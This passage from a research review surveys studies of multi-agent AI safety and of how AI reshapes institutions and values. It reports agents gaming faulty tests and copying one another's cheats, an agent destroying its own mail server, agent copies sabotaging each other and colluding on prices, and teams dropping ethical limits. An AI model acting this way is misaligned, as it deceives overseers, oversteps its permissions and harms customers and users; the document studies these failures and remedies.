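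Part of the difference between teams and lone agents comes from the team's instructions rather than their teammates. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

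Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and shows a method that works, while a rejected one still shows the method.

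Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours over five rounds, and one planted agent always cheated. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

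Cheating did not persist in these networks, where none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. It lasted longer within a single conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

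### Why the same agents can give different outcomes

Cheating can spread through one group of agents and die out in another made of identical agents, if more agents see each cheat in the first group. As an example with invented numbers, suppose k other agents see each cheat, and each copies it with probability 0.2. One cheat then leads to 0.2 × k new ones on average. At k = 4 the average is 0.8, so 100 cheats fall to about 11 after ten rounds. At k = 6 it is 1.2, and 100 cheats grow to about 620, if enough agents have not yet seen one. Chance also matters when cheats are rare. Even at k = 6, a chain that starts from a single cheat eventually dies out about 63 per cent of the time.

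Real agents also see honest work, which dilutes the cheats. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, allow for this in a model of a chain of coders, each of whom learns from k earlier solutions that passed a weak check. They prove that a rare cheat multiplies at each step by about

R = k × θ/u,

where θ is the probability that a coder cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among its k examples, and u is the probability that it passes the check after seeing none. The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, a coder that passes 80 per cent of the time has R = 0.625. On harder problems, where it passes only 40 per cent of the time, R is 1.25. The coder is no more willing to cheat than before, but there is less honest code to copy.

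Hu and colleagues trained small open models until they cheated, then gave their code to other models as examples. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as the chain of agents grew longer. On hard problems, one kind of cheat became more common along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive. Models varied widely in how readily they copied cheats. Given five examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 74 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 almost never. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and received the test results, it then cheated in up to a quarter of cases, which a test of first attempts alone would have missed.

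A group's history can matter too. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told agents what the rest of their group thought and asked them to choose between two opinions, A and B. Across nine models, the probability of choosing A closely followed

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)]),

where m runs from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A), β measures conformity and h measures the model's own leaning towards A. Take β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks A about 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group supports B, it picks A only 4 per cent of the time, so the majority for B holds. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.3, it picks A 8 per cent of the time, which is more than the current 5 per cent, and the group drifts back towards A.

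De Marzo and colleagues found both patterns. On a question about gender and biological sex, 50 copies of the model Gemma 3 always moved to one side from an even start, but nearly always stayed on the other side if 90 per cent of them started there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion could permanently shift the group, even after those agents left. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group always returned to renewables. In this study, "misaligned" means only that a group settles on the opinion it would not have reached from an even start, so the study shows that groups can get stuck but provides little evidence about harmful conduct. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can also create biases that the individual models lack, and that the effect of group size is nonlinear.

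### When agents divide the work

Groups can also behave worse than their members without anyone copying a bad example. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. Ten were consulting proposals based on real enforcement cases. In one, a regional bank wants higher profits; in the real case, a lender had pursued them through discriminatory loans. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met the business goals better than single agents did, but followed the model's ethical guidelines less well. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explain only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks. Human raters also judged single agents' proposals more ethical, scoring them 0.72 on average and teams' proposals 0.38, on a scale from 0 to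 1.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Managers had split each task into narrow pieces, and ethical limits they left out of those pieces tended to get lost. Some agents emailed their concerns to teammates, who ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. In a software task, one agent proposed a news recommender that maximised misinformation, and its reviewer approved the plan despite having written a more balanced one itself.

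*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether members of a team each leave safety to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95 per cent target meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445, and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to favour.

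A single Claude Mythos Preview agent favoured safety much more than a team of nine did, and the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap between single agent and team was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On the news recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. More capable models therefore don't reliably have smaller gaps, and a small gap on one task doesn't predict a small gap on another.

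In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Across models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours. The adjustment is correlational, and it explained much less of the gap in the recommender task. Still, it is plausible that teams do worse because their agents check and fix less, since each agent has sensible reasons to hold back. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work uninvited could also cause harm.

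### Agents with real accounts, and agents with rivals

Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, chat and unrestricted control of their own computers, and let twenty researchers befriend or attack them for two weeks. They recorded ten security failures and six cases of safe behaviour. One agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a stranger's secret. Another refused to "share" emails containing a bank account number but agreed to "forward" them. Most of these failures involved one agent and one person, so they are flaws in individual agents. Interactions between agents mattered in a few. In one, a researcher altered a document that an agent trusted, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and passed the document on to them. The study shows that failures can spread between agents, but it had no single-agent comparison, so it doesn't show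 how much worse the group made them.

For some failures, no such comparison is possible. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. The copies assumed that somebody was obstructing them. They locked one another out and planted disguised programs that killed the others' work. A lone agent with any one of these instructions would have had no other agent to fight. In another experiment, each agent had to maximise its own profit as a seller. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched prices through the public listings. Each seller did what its owner asked, at the customers' expense. By Christiano's definition, every one of these agents is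 aligned, so training them to follow their owners' wishes more closely would not help.

### Groups that behave better

Agents can also improve one another's behaviour. In Shapira's study, an agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and another agent, Mira. Doug warned Mira, and they agreed on a more cautious policy, although nobody had told them to. In Vaid's experiments, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. Timing mattered, because 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals that agents pass on by persuading one another, and these failed to spread to agents with explicit warnings about self-propagating ideas.

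These cases show honest agents repairing damage that other agents caused or might have caused. Only a few results meet the stricter standard of a group doing better than one agent alone. Srinivasan and colleagues gave teams in the consulting tasks an independent ethics lead with authority over the whole team, and with Claude Opus 4.1 these teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent. For the sepsis program, the best remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down its safety requirements. Teams then did about as well as a single agent that had been told it was responsible for safety. Ordinary review by colleagues did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

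Separate checkers did better against cheating. Every checker that Hu and colleagues put into the loop between a planner and a coder reduced how many cheats got through, in several cases almost to zero. But even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. In Anthropic's test of a conflict over programming languages, agents using its newer model, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or did not end. A group's behaviour therefore depends on its members' training as well as on how it is organised.

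### General intelligence from many limited agents

Most of these teams were small and designed by researchers. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with large networks that nobody designs as a whole. They call a network that reaches general intelligence a patchwork AGI, and they expect one mainly for economic reasons. The most capable model costs more than most tasks are worth, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and specialised agents emerge to meet the demand. Shared communication standards then let the agents find one another and delegate work. A better program for assigning tasks might suddenly make the whole network far more capable. This could go unnoticed, because no single model would have changed.

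The idea draws heavily on Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a 2019 model of how advanced AI might develop. Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to its own task, than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues work out what this would mean for safety. Part of their case is now weaker, because it relies on models being unable to complete software tasks longer than about three hours, and single models have improved a great deal since then. Their argument from cost is stronger, because a specialised model may remain slightly cheaper even when the best models become cheap.

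They propose four layers of protection: the rules of the market in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be cut off from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check their code, payments and messages before these affected the real world. These checks would be slow, and a company that skipped them would have an advantage, so the market layer probably depends on regulation.

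Several of these layers could fail together if they relied on copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies may have fewer conflicts of interest, but Anthropic found that they also make the same mistakes. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. In another, agents sharing a queue sent it 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

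Governments and companies have begun to treat groups of AI agents as a separate subject. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, experts agreed on ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is multi-agent stability, alongside more familiar principles such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. The experts also call for adversarial tests of agents working together. They regard several of the other principles as better established and say methods for groups are still being researched.

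### A property of groups or a flaw in each agent?

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default": aligned members do not automatically make an aligned group. Alternatively, the members may never have been well aligned, and being in a group only revealed it. Vaid's results are good evidence for this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, so a group of such agents would have had no cheating to pass on. Among other agents, 72 of 84 repeated the cheat when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate, so most of the effect seems to come from seeing a cheat that worked, whoever wrote it.

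The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident in which agents picked up exploits from one another on a message board. The foundation thinks the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, most of the group would have been trying to cheat before the agents learned from one another.

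Better models have narrowed the gap on some tasks but not others. When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the news recommender, both teams and single agents improved, but the gap stayed at 0.14. The later Mythos Preview had a very large gap on a version of the sepsis task. Teams can also score poorly without a gap. GPT-4.1 showed no gap in the consulting tasks, but its ethics scores were low even when it worked alone.

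The best evidence that these failures can be a property of the group is that reorganising a team can remove them without changing the model, as the safety lead did. A group can also fail more often than its members simply because every agent has to succeed. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each agent in one kind of ten-member group succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but all ten succeeded together only 69 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent expected if their errors were independent. With Claude Opus 4.8, however, accuracy per agent fell from 89 to 15 per cent as the group grew from two to ten, so the size of the group alone changed how individual agents behaved.

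This last case fits both readings. A group of AI agents acts only through its members' responses to what they see, so in principle developers could train away every harmful response. The practical question is whether they can do this by working on one agent at a time.

An experiment could test this by saving everything that the members of a failing group saw and replaying it to fresh copies working alone. If the copies failed just as often, single-agent tests could detect the flaw, provided they included the right material. Vaid's planted records come close to this step. Researchers would then train some copies alone on such replays until they behaved well, and compare them with untrained copies, both alone and in new groups with unfamiliar tasks and different divisions of work. If the trained agents behaved as well in the new groups as they did alone, the cause was a flaw in each agent that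 training could remove. If they passed every test alone but the new groups failed, developers would have to treat the failure as a property of groups.

The experiment would also have to vary group size, because partly effective training can look completely successful in a small group. Suppose training cuts the chance that an observer copies a cheat from 0.2 to 0.05. With six observers, each cheat now leads to an average of 0.3 new ones, so the cheating dies out. With 30 observers, it leads to 1.5, so the cheating spreads. The training has only raised the threshold for spreading from 5 observers to 20.

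*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing one rule of interaction at a time, such as who sees whose work, in what order agents act, or what they remember. The paper uses this approach to study why agents reading a shared news feed converge on the same stories, separating the effect of visible likes from the effect of a story's position. Using it on both trained and untrained agents would show which rules still cause trouble after training. No published study appears to have trained agents individually on replays from failed groups and then tested them in new groups. The comparison of Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 has a similar form, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell what closed the gaps.

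## Can the alignment of AI be separated from the alignment of institutions?

Groups of AI agents work inside companies and governments, which have aims of their own. Yudkowsky treats aligning AI and aligning these institutions as separate tasks, whereas Kulveit's group thinks a change in either one greatly affects the other.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suspect that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want more because they need people than because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts. By their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output and payments for labour about 60 per cent, so firms have to please consumers, most of whom earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can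 refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them.

If AI does the work, institutions need people less. Firms that insist on human decisions lose to faster rivals, and countries face the same pressure from one another. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks. People might grow richer for a time while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford basic necessities.

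### From wages to schools and back

Tax revenue is one example of how this could happen. Suppose a government raises 80 billion a year from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on companies. A school programme costs 5 billion a year and eventually raises wages by a tenth, which brings in another 8 billion a year. The programme pays for itself, so even a government with no interest in children would keep it.

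Now suppose AI takes over most jobs, and wage taxes bring in only 20 billion. The same programme now brings in 2 billion, for a net loss of 3 billion, so a government that cares only about its budget cuts it. The next generation is less skilled, employers have more reason to use AI, and wage tax revenue falls again.

The damage can spread to government. Companies that profit from AI have more money for lobbying and advertising, and the government has more reason to listen to them. Voters might respond by demanding a share of AI profits as a regular income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the burden of supporting people onto the state, making those who used to fund the government depend on it. If AI had also replaced the police and the army, the government could act against a crowd without needing people who might refuse.

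The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources rather than from taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that language models process), argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments have spent a lot on their citizens while sharing little power with them, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can withstand a weaker link between taxes and work. AI would be a harder test, because oil states still need human officials and police.

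### Großmann's three claims

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that alignment has no well-defined target, because people's values conflict and change, and that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex AI will meet it in every situation. It also argues that an AI that did meet the target could still cause serious harm through its effects on other systems and institutions. Success at one level therefore does not guarantee success at the next, whether the step is from one model to a group or from a group to society.

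Großmann illustrates the third claim with predictive policing, citing a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records show six crimes in one and four in the other. Software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime. The police then record crimes only there, so after 100 more records the totals are 106 and 4. Each record is accurate, but the totals increasingly misrepresent how crime is distributed across the city. This particular failure has a technical solution, because better software could account for where the police had looked, but a developer would find the problem only by studying the police as well as the software.

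The second claim relies partly on theorems about computation. Großmann cites a result that it is NP-hard to check whether a simple type of neural network has some alignment property on every possible input, so no known method does this quickly in all cases. For systems that can run any program, no general method exists. Another result is that no finite set of tests can certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

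Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case limits. They rule out a procedure that could certify every system, but not a proof about one system that its developers built to be easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers often prove that a particular program will. Großmann replies that such proofs are only as reliable as the description of the world they assume. That is a reasonable doubt about open-ended use, but it is a judgement about practice and does not follow from the theorems.

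The same is true of Großmann's argument about scale. If a model fails once in ten million conversations and has 500 million a day, it fails 50 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the failures are and whether one failure leads to others.

Großmann accepts that experiments on groups of agents, such as those of Shen and colleagues, do not show that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The claim that alignment need not carry over from individual agents to groups is also weaker than the claim that the alignment of AI and the alignment of institutions are coupled. If models and institutions each need their own work, separate teams can do it. Separating the work becomes much harder if AI changes the standard that its developers are trying to meet.

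### AI that changes the values used to judge it

Großmann calls this performative target shift. People who live with AI companions for years may come to accept more independent AI, and then approve of behaviour they would once have rejected. A developer who measured alignment by approval would record an improvement even if the model had stayed the same. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that once AI can change preferences, an instruction to satisfy them is incomplete until somebody decides which preferences count. This is the self-unalignment problem applied to a whole society rather than one person.

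AI could also keep people's values from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model users whose assistants learn their values and also influence them. Let V be a user's values, M the assistant's estimate of them, and E the values that would best suit current conditions. Leaving out social influence and random change, at each step

V changes by α(M − V) + w(E − V), and M changes by λ(V − M),

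where α is the assistant's influence, w is how fast the user learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. If E moves steadily by v per step, the user ends up behind it by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With v = 1 and w = 0.5, a user without an assistant lags by 2. An assistant with α = 0.3 increases the lag to 8 if it updates slowly (λ = 0.1), but only to 3 if it updates faster (λ = 0.6). The slow assistant holds the user back because it is faithful to what the user used to value.

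The paper therefore argues for assistants that adapt. But failing to adapt is harmful only if the new conditions favour better values, and a society can also become crueller. The paper acknowledges that resisting a social trend is sometimes morally necessary.

### Evidence that people and AI change each other

Microsoft's chatbot Sydney is a small real example of a loop between AI and culture. Its outbursts became news, and the news entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, easily adopts a similar persona.

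Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people to an AI and back. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65 per cent of sets as sad. New participants then gave their own answer to each set before seeing the network's. Their rate of "sad" answers rose from 50 per cent before they began seeing the network's answers to an average of 56 per cent afterwards, reaching 61 per cent by the end. The bias did not grow when participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's.

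The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. It reproduced a bias of 3 percentage points when Glickman and Sharot trained it on almost perfect labels, but answered "sad" every time when the labels were random apart from the same bias. An accurate AI improved people's judgement, so better AI can make this influence useful instead of harmful. Glickman and Sharot also ran the feedback loop only once, and did not train a second network on the newly biased participants' answers.

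Other experiments have tested whether AI can change people's opinions. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reprints the abstract of a study in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their stated views moved towards that side. Warning them about the bias did not prevent this, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with 76,977 people, extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate.

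Discussion can also change the beliefs that AI systems express. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 54.7 per cent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety.

These studies show influence in each direction, but not that the effects build on each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, calculate when they would. In their model, one AI learns from N − 1 users and tells all of them what it has concluded. Each user treats this as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. If the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, the group becomes confident in a false belief when

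(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise approaches the truth. With 100 users and λ₂ = 0.1, the threshold is at λ₁ = 0.1. With millions of users, very small weights would be enough. But an AI that learns from more people may also give each of them less weight, so the formula does not show that today's chatbots have crossed the threshold.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of this in a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version. But over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested a decline, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence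 preliminary, since something else may have changed when the versions did.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models such a loop, in which a company retrains its AI on the outputs that users choose while users' tastes drift towards whatever the AI produces. In the model, a type of output with a large enough early lead takes over completely if the company uses no other data, but enough outside data in every round prevents this.

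In a simplified example with two types of output, users' choices double the odds of one type in each round. Its share rises from 60 per cent to 75, 86 and 92 per cent, and eventually approaches 100. If half the training data always comes from a fixed human collection split evenly between the two types, the share settles at 64 per cent wherever it starts. Such a collection requires material that AI has not influenced, which will be harder to find as more people write with AI.

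### Attempts to measure disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI alone does not meet this standard. Existing measurements capture much less than this.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could lead users to form false beliefs or leave moral judgements and personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated them above average.

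Training on such ratings may reinforce the problem. But the increase could reflect a change in who sends feedback, and the study mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. The study also concerns individuals, and a person who lets an AI write their love messages may still live under a government that responds to voters.

A mathematical version comes from Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The index compares what a person could have achieved without an AI adviser with what they achieve with one, judged by their original goals. The share of their behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes from one round to the next:

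new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, ε rises from 0 to 0.20, 0.35 and 0.46, and approaches 0.80. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI rewarded for approval does best by simply answering in sessions of 15 rounds, but in sessions of 16 it does better by building reliance first. A safety test that used only short sessions would miss this. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, which is probably how many people use it.

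*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes measuring whole countries by a weighted average of four quantities: the share of popular culture that people create, the share of decisions about distributing it that people make, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. This would measure participation better than it measures influence, because a population could write all its own songs and still be ignored by its government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how complex laws have become. None of these measures would directly show whether people could still change the direction their society is taking.

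### Could people repair their institutions?

Some evidence supports the reply that people could use aligned AI to repair their institutions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) concludes that parts of AI-assisted public debate can work in carefully designed settings, though not yet reliably elsewhere. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes AI-generated comments flooding public consultations on new US regulations, but expects that AI could make government agencies easier to scrutinise if the agencies design it for that purpose. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes giving AI itself the goal of increasing human power and distributing it fairly. But somebody has to build and use such systems, and an institution that benefits from people's dependence has little reason to. This remedy therefore depends partly on institutions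 that already work.

People can also vote, legislate and protest. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In the past, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed how societies used them. Jedlička expects AI to provoke serious conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

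Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and protest, but they expect companies to lobby against regulation and AI-run policing to weaken protest. Jedlička's objection is convincing for the early stages, while governments still need workers and soldiers, but less so later, when people may have lost the means to resist. Much therefore depends on whether people react before they lose their leverage.

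### How to tell strong coupling from weak

All these loops could exist and still have little effect. Suppose a fall of one percentage point in the wage share of tax revenue leads, after one trip round the loop, to a further fall of g points. The total fall is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1. If g is 0.1, the total is about 1.1 points and ignoring the loop would be a small mistake, but if g is 0.9, the total is 10 points. None of the studies above estimates g for a government or an economy.

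Researchers could try to estimate the strength of the coupling between AI and institutions by comparing regions whose industries were more or less open to automation before current AI existed. Duranton and Turner similarly used old routes to study roads. Researchers would measure whether governments in the more exposed regions became less responsive to residents, and whether the resulting policies then sped up automation. The coupling is strong only if both effects are large.

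To test whether an AI changes its users' values, a company could give some communities a model that it keeps retraining on their feedback, and others a model that it leaves unchanged. People who used neither model would judge the answers of both. If users of the retrained model approved of answers that the outside judges rejected, and this gap grew with every round of retraining and faster than in the other communities, the AI would be shifting the standard by which its users judge it. A small gap that soon stopped growing would suggest that the AI and its users' values are only weakly coupled.

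Another experiment could test separability directly in organisations that use AI to make decisions, such as benefit offices. Some would get a better-aligned model, some stronger human oversight, some both, and the rest neither. Suppose the better model alone prevents 20 harmful decisions per 1,000 and the oversight alone prevents 10. If the two together prevent about 30, separate teams can work on them without losing much. If they prevent only 5, or as many as 60, the value of each depends heavily on the other, and researchers would have to study them together.

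## Which research questions these framings have produced

A critic of "systems thinking" argued that its advocates should show that a model from complexity science explains something otherwise unexplained or outperforms a rival model. The critic warned that until they do, their claims risk being impossible to refute.

### Twelve questions

Researchers who take a complex-systems or hierarchical view of alignment have raised at least twelve fairly precise questions. Other fields already ask some of these questions, or similar ones.

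| Question | Framing | What would count as an answer | State in December 2026 | Asked without the framing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does pooling agents' probability distributions benefit every member? | Coalitional agency | A rule that tells from the distributions whether any weights will work | Proved in part | Partly, in statistics and welfare economics |
| Which procedure would expected utility maximisers choose for making decisions together? | Coalitional agency | A theorem that specifies the agents and the procedures open to them | Untouched as a theorem | Partly, in public choice theory |
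| What one type of mathematical object can describe a group, its members and their effects on each other (a vertical game theory)? | Hierarchical agency | A theory that meets Kulveit's three requirements and can handle a case like the cult | Untouched, apart from results about a single level | Probably not |
| What does it mean for a superagent to be kind to its subagents? | Hierarchical agency | A definition that separates inner dictatorship from cooperation even when outward behaviour is the same | Untouched | Only about states and citizens |
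| When does a set of agents count as one agent? | Hierarchical agency | A test that agrees with how well people can predict real groups by treating them as agents | Worked out in a toy model | Yes, in philosophy |
| Does one neural network contain parts that pursue different outcomes and respond to each other? | Hierarchical and coalitional agency | Two such parts, located in a network and confirmed by intervening on them | Tested indirectly, none found | Yes, about human minds |
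| How does a model's idea of what it is change what it resists? | Hierarchical agency | An experiment that changes only the self-description and measures actions with real consequences | Tested in hypothetical choices | Partly, in philosophy |
| When does cheating spread through a group of AI agents? | Complex systems | A threshold, measured in some groups, that predicts what happens in others | Proved in a simple model, measured on programming tasks | Probably, by analogy with epidemics |
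| Do agents that behave well alone also behave well together? | Complex systems | A test of whether training single agents on replays from failed groups fixes new groups | Measured on some tasks, cause unsettled | Yes, in multi-agent learning |
| Does gradually improving oversight teach a model to deceive? | Complex systems | A comparison of strong early oversight with improving oversight that measures deception itself | Tested on related problems, with mixed results | Probably, in research on reward hacking |
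| When people lose some influence over an institution to AI, how much further loss follows? | Complex systems | An estimate of the loop's strength in a real economy or government | Untouched for whole societies | Partly, in research on oil states |
| When do learning agents switch between exploiting one another and cooperating? | Complex systems | Conditions that predict the switch in large groups of capable agents | Calculated for two simple agents | Yes, in game theory and multi-agent learning |

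The question about pooling draws on two older fields. Statisticians combine experts' forecasts by linear or logarithmic pooling, and welfare economists add up people's utilities with weights. Lee and colleagues describe the weighted sum as well established and their own contribution as applying it inside neural networks. But statisticians mostly want the combined forecast to be accurate. It would be odd to ask whether each expert gains when events follow the pooled forecast instead of their own, unless the experts are seen as agents who want their forecasts to come true. The theorems about unanimous benefit depend on this criterion, which came from treating the experts as agents.

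Researchers in multi-agent learning asked a version of the question about groups long before companies built teams of language models. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, surveyed ways to design large systems of agents that each learn from rewards, with little central control, so that the whole system scores well on a "world utility function". They wanted to choose rewards that would, for example, stop a fleet of taxis from all crowding onto the same motorway. A company that builds a team from copies of a finished language model has less freedom, because training is over and the company can only find out how the copies behave together.

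A vertical game theory is the item least likely to have come from another field, though Kulveit's readers disagreed about whether existing theory is already enough. One asked whether a vertical theory would cover police forces, immune systems and social norms, which all keep the parts of a larger whole cooperating, and suggested judging candidate theories by such cases. Another replied that most of these cases rest on two familiar principles: the players meet repeatedly, and they can credibly punish anyone who defects. Those principles explain why a citizen obeys a law for fear of the police, but not what changes when the citizen comes to believe in the law, which is closer to Kulveit's example of the loyal employee. A third reader pointed to compositional game theory, which builds large games out of smaller ones. Its building blocks are games, however, so modelling agents made of agents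 would take a further step.

Researchers have made the least progress on vertical game theory and kindness, the two questions that come most directly from the framing. They have made more progress on questions that other fields might have reached anyway. The main exception to this pattern is the question of what a model takes itself to be.

### What a model counts as itself

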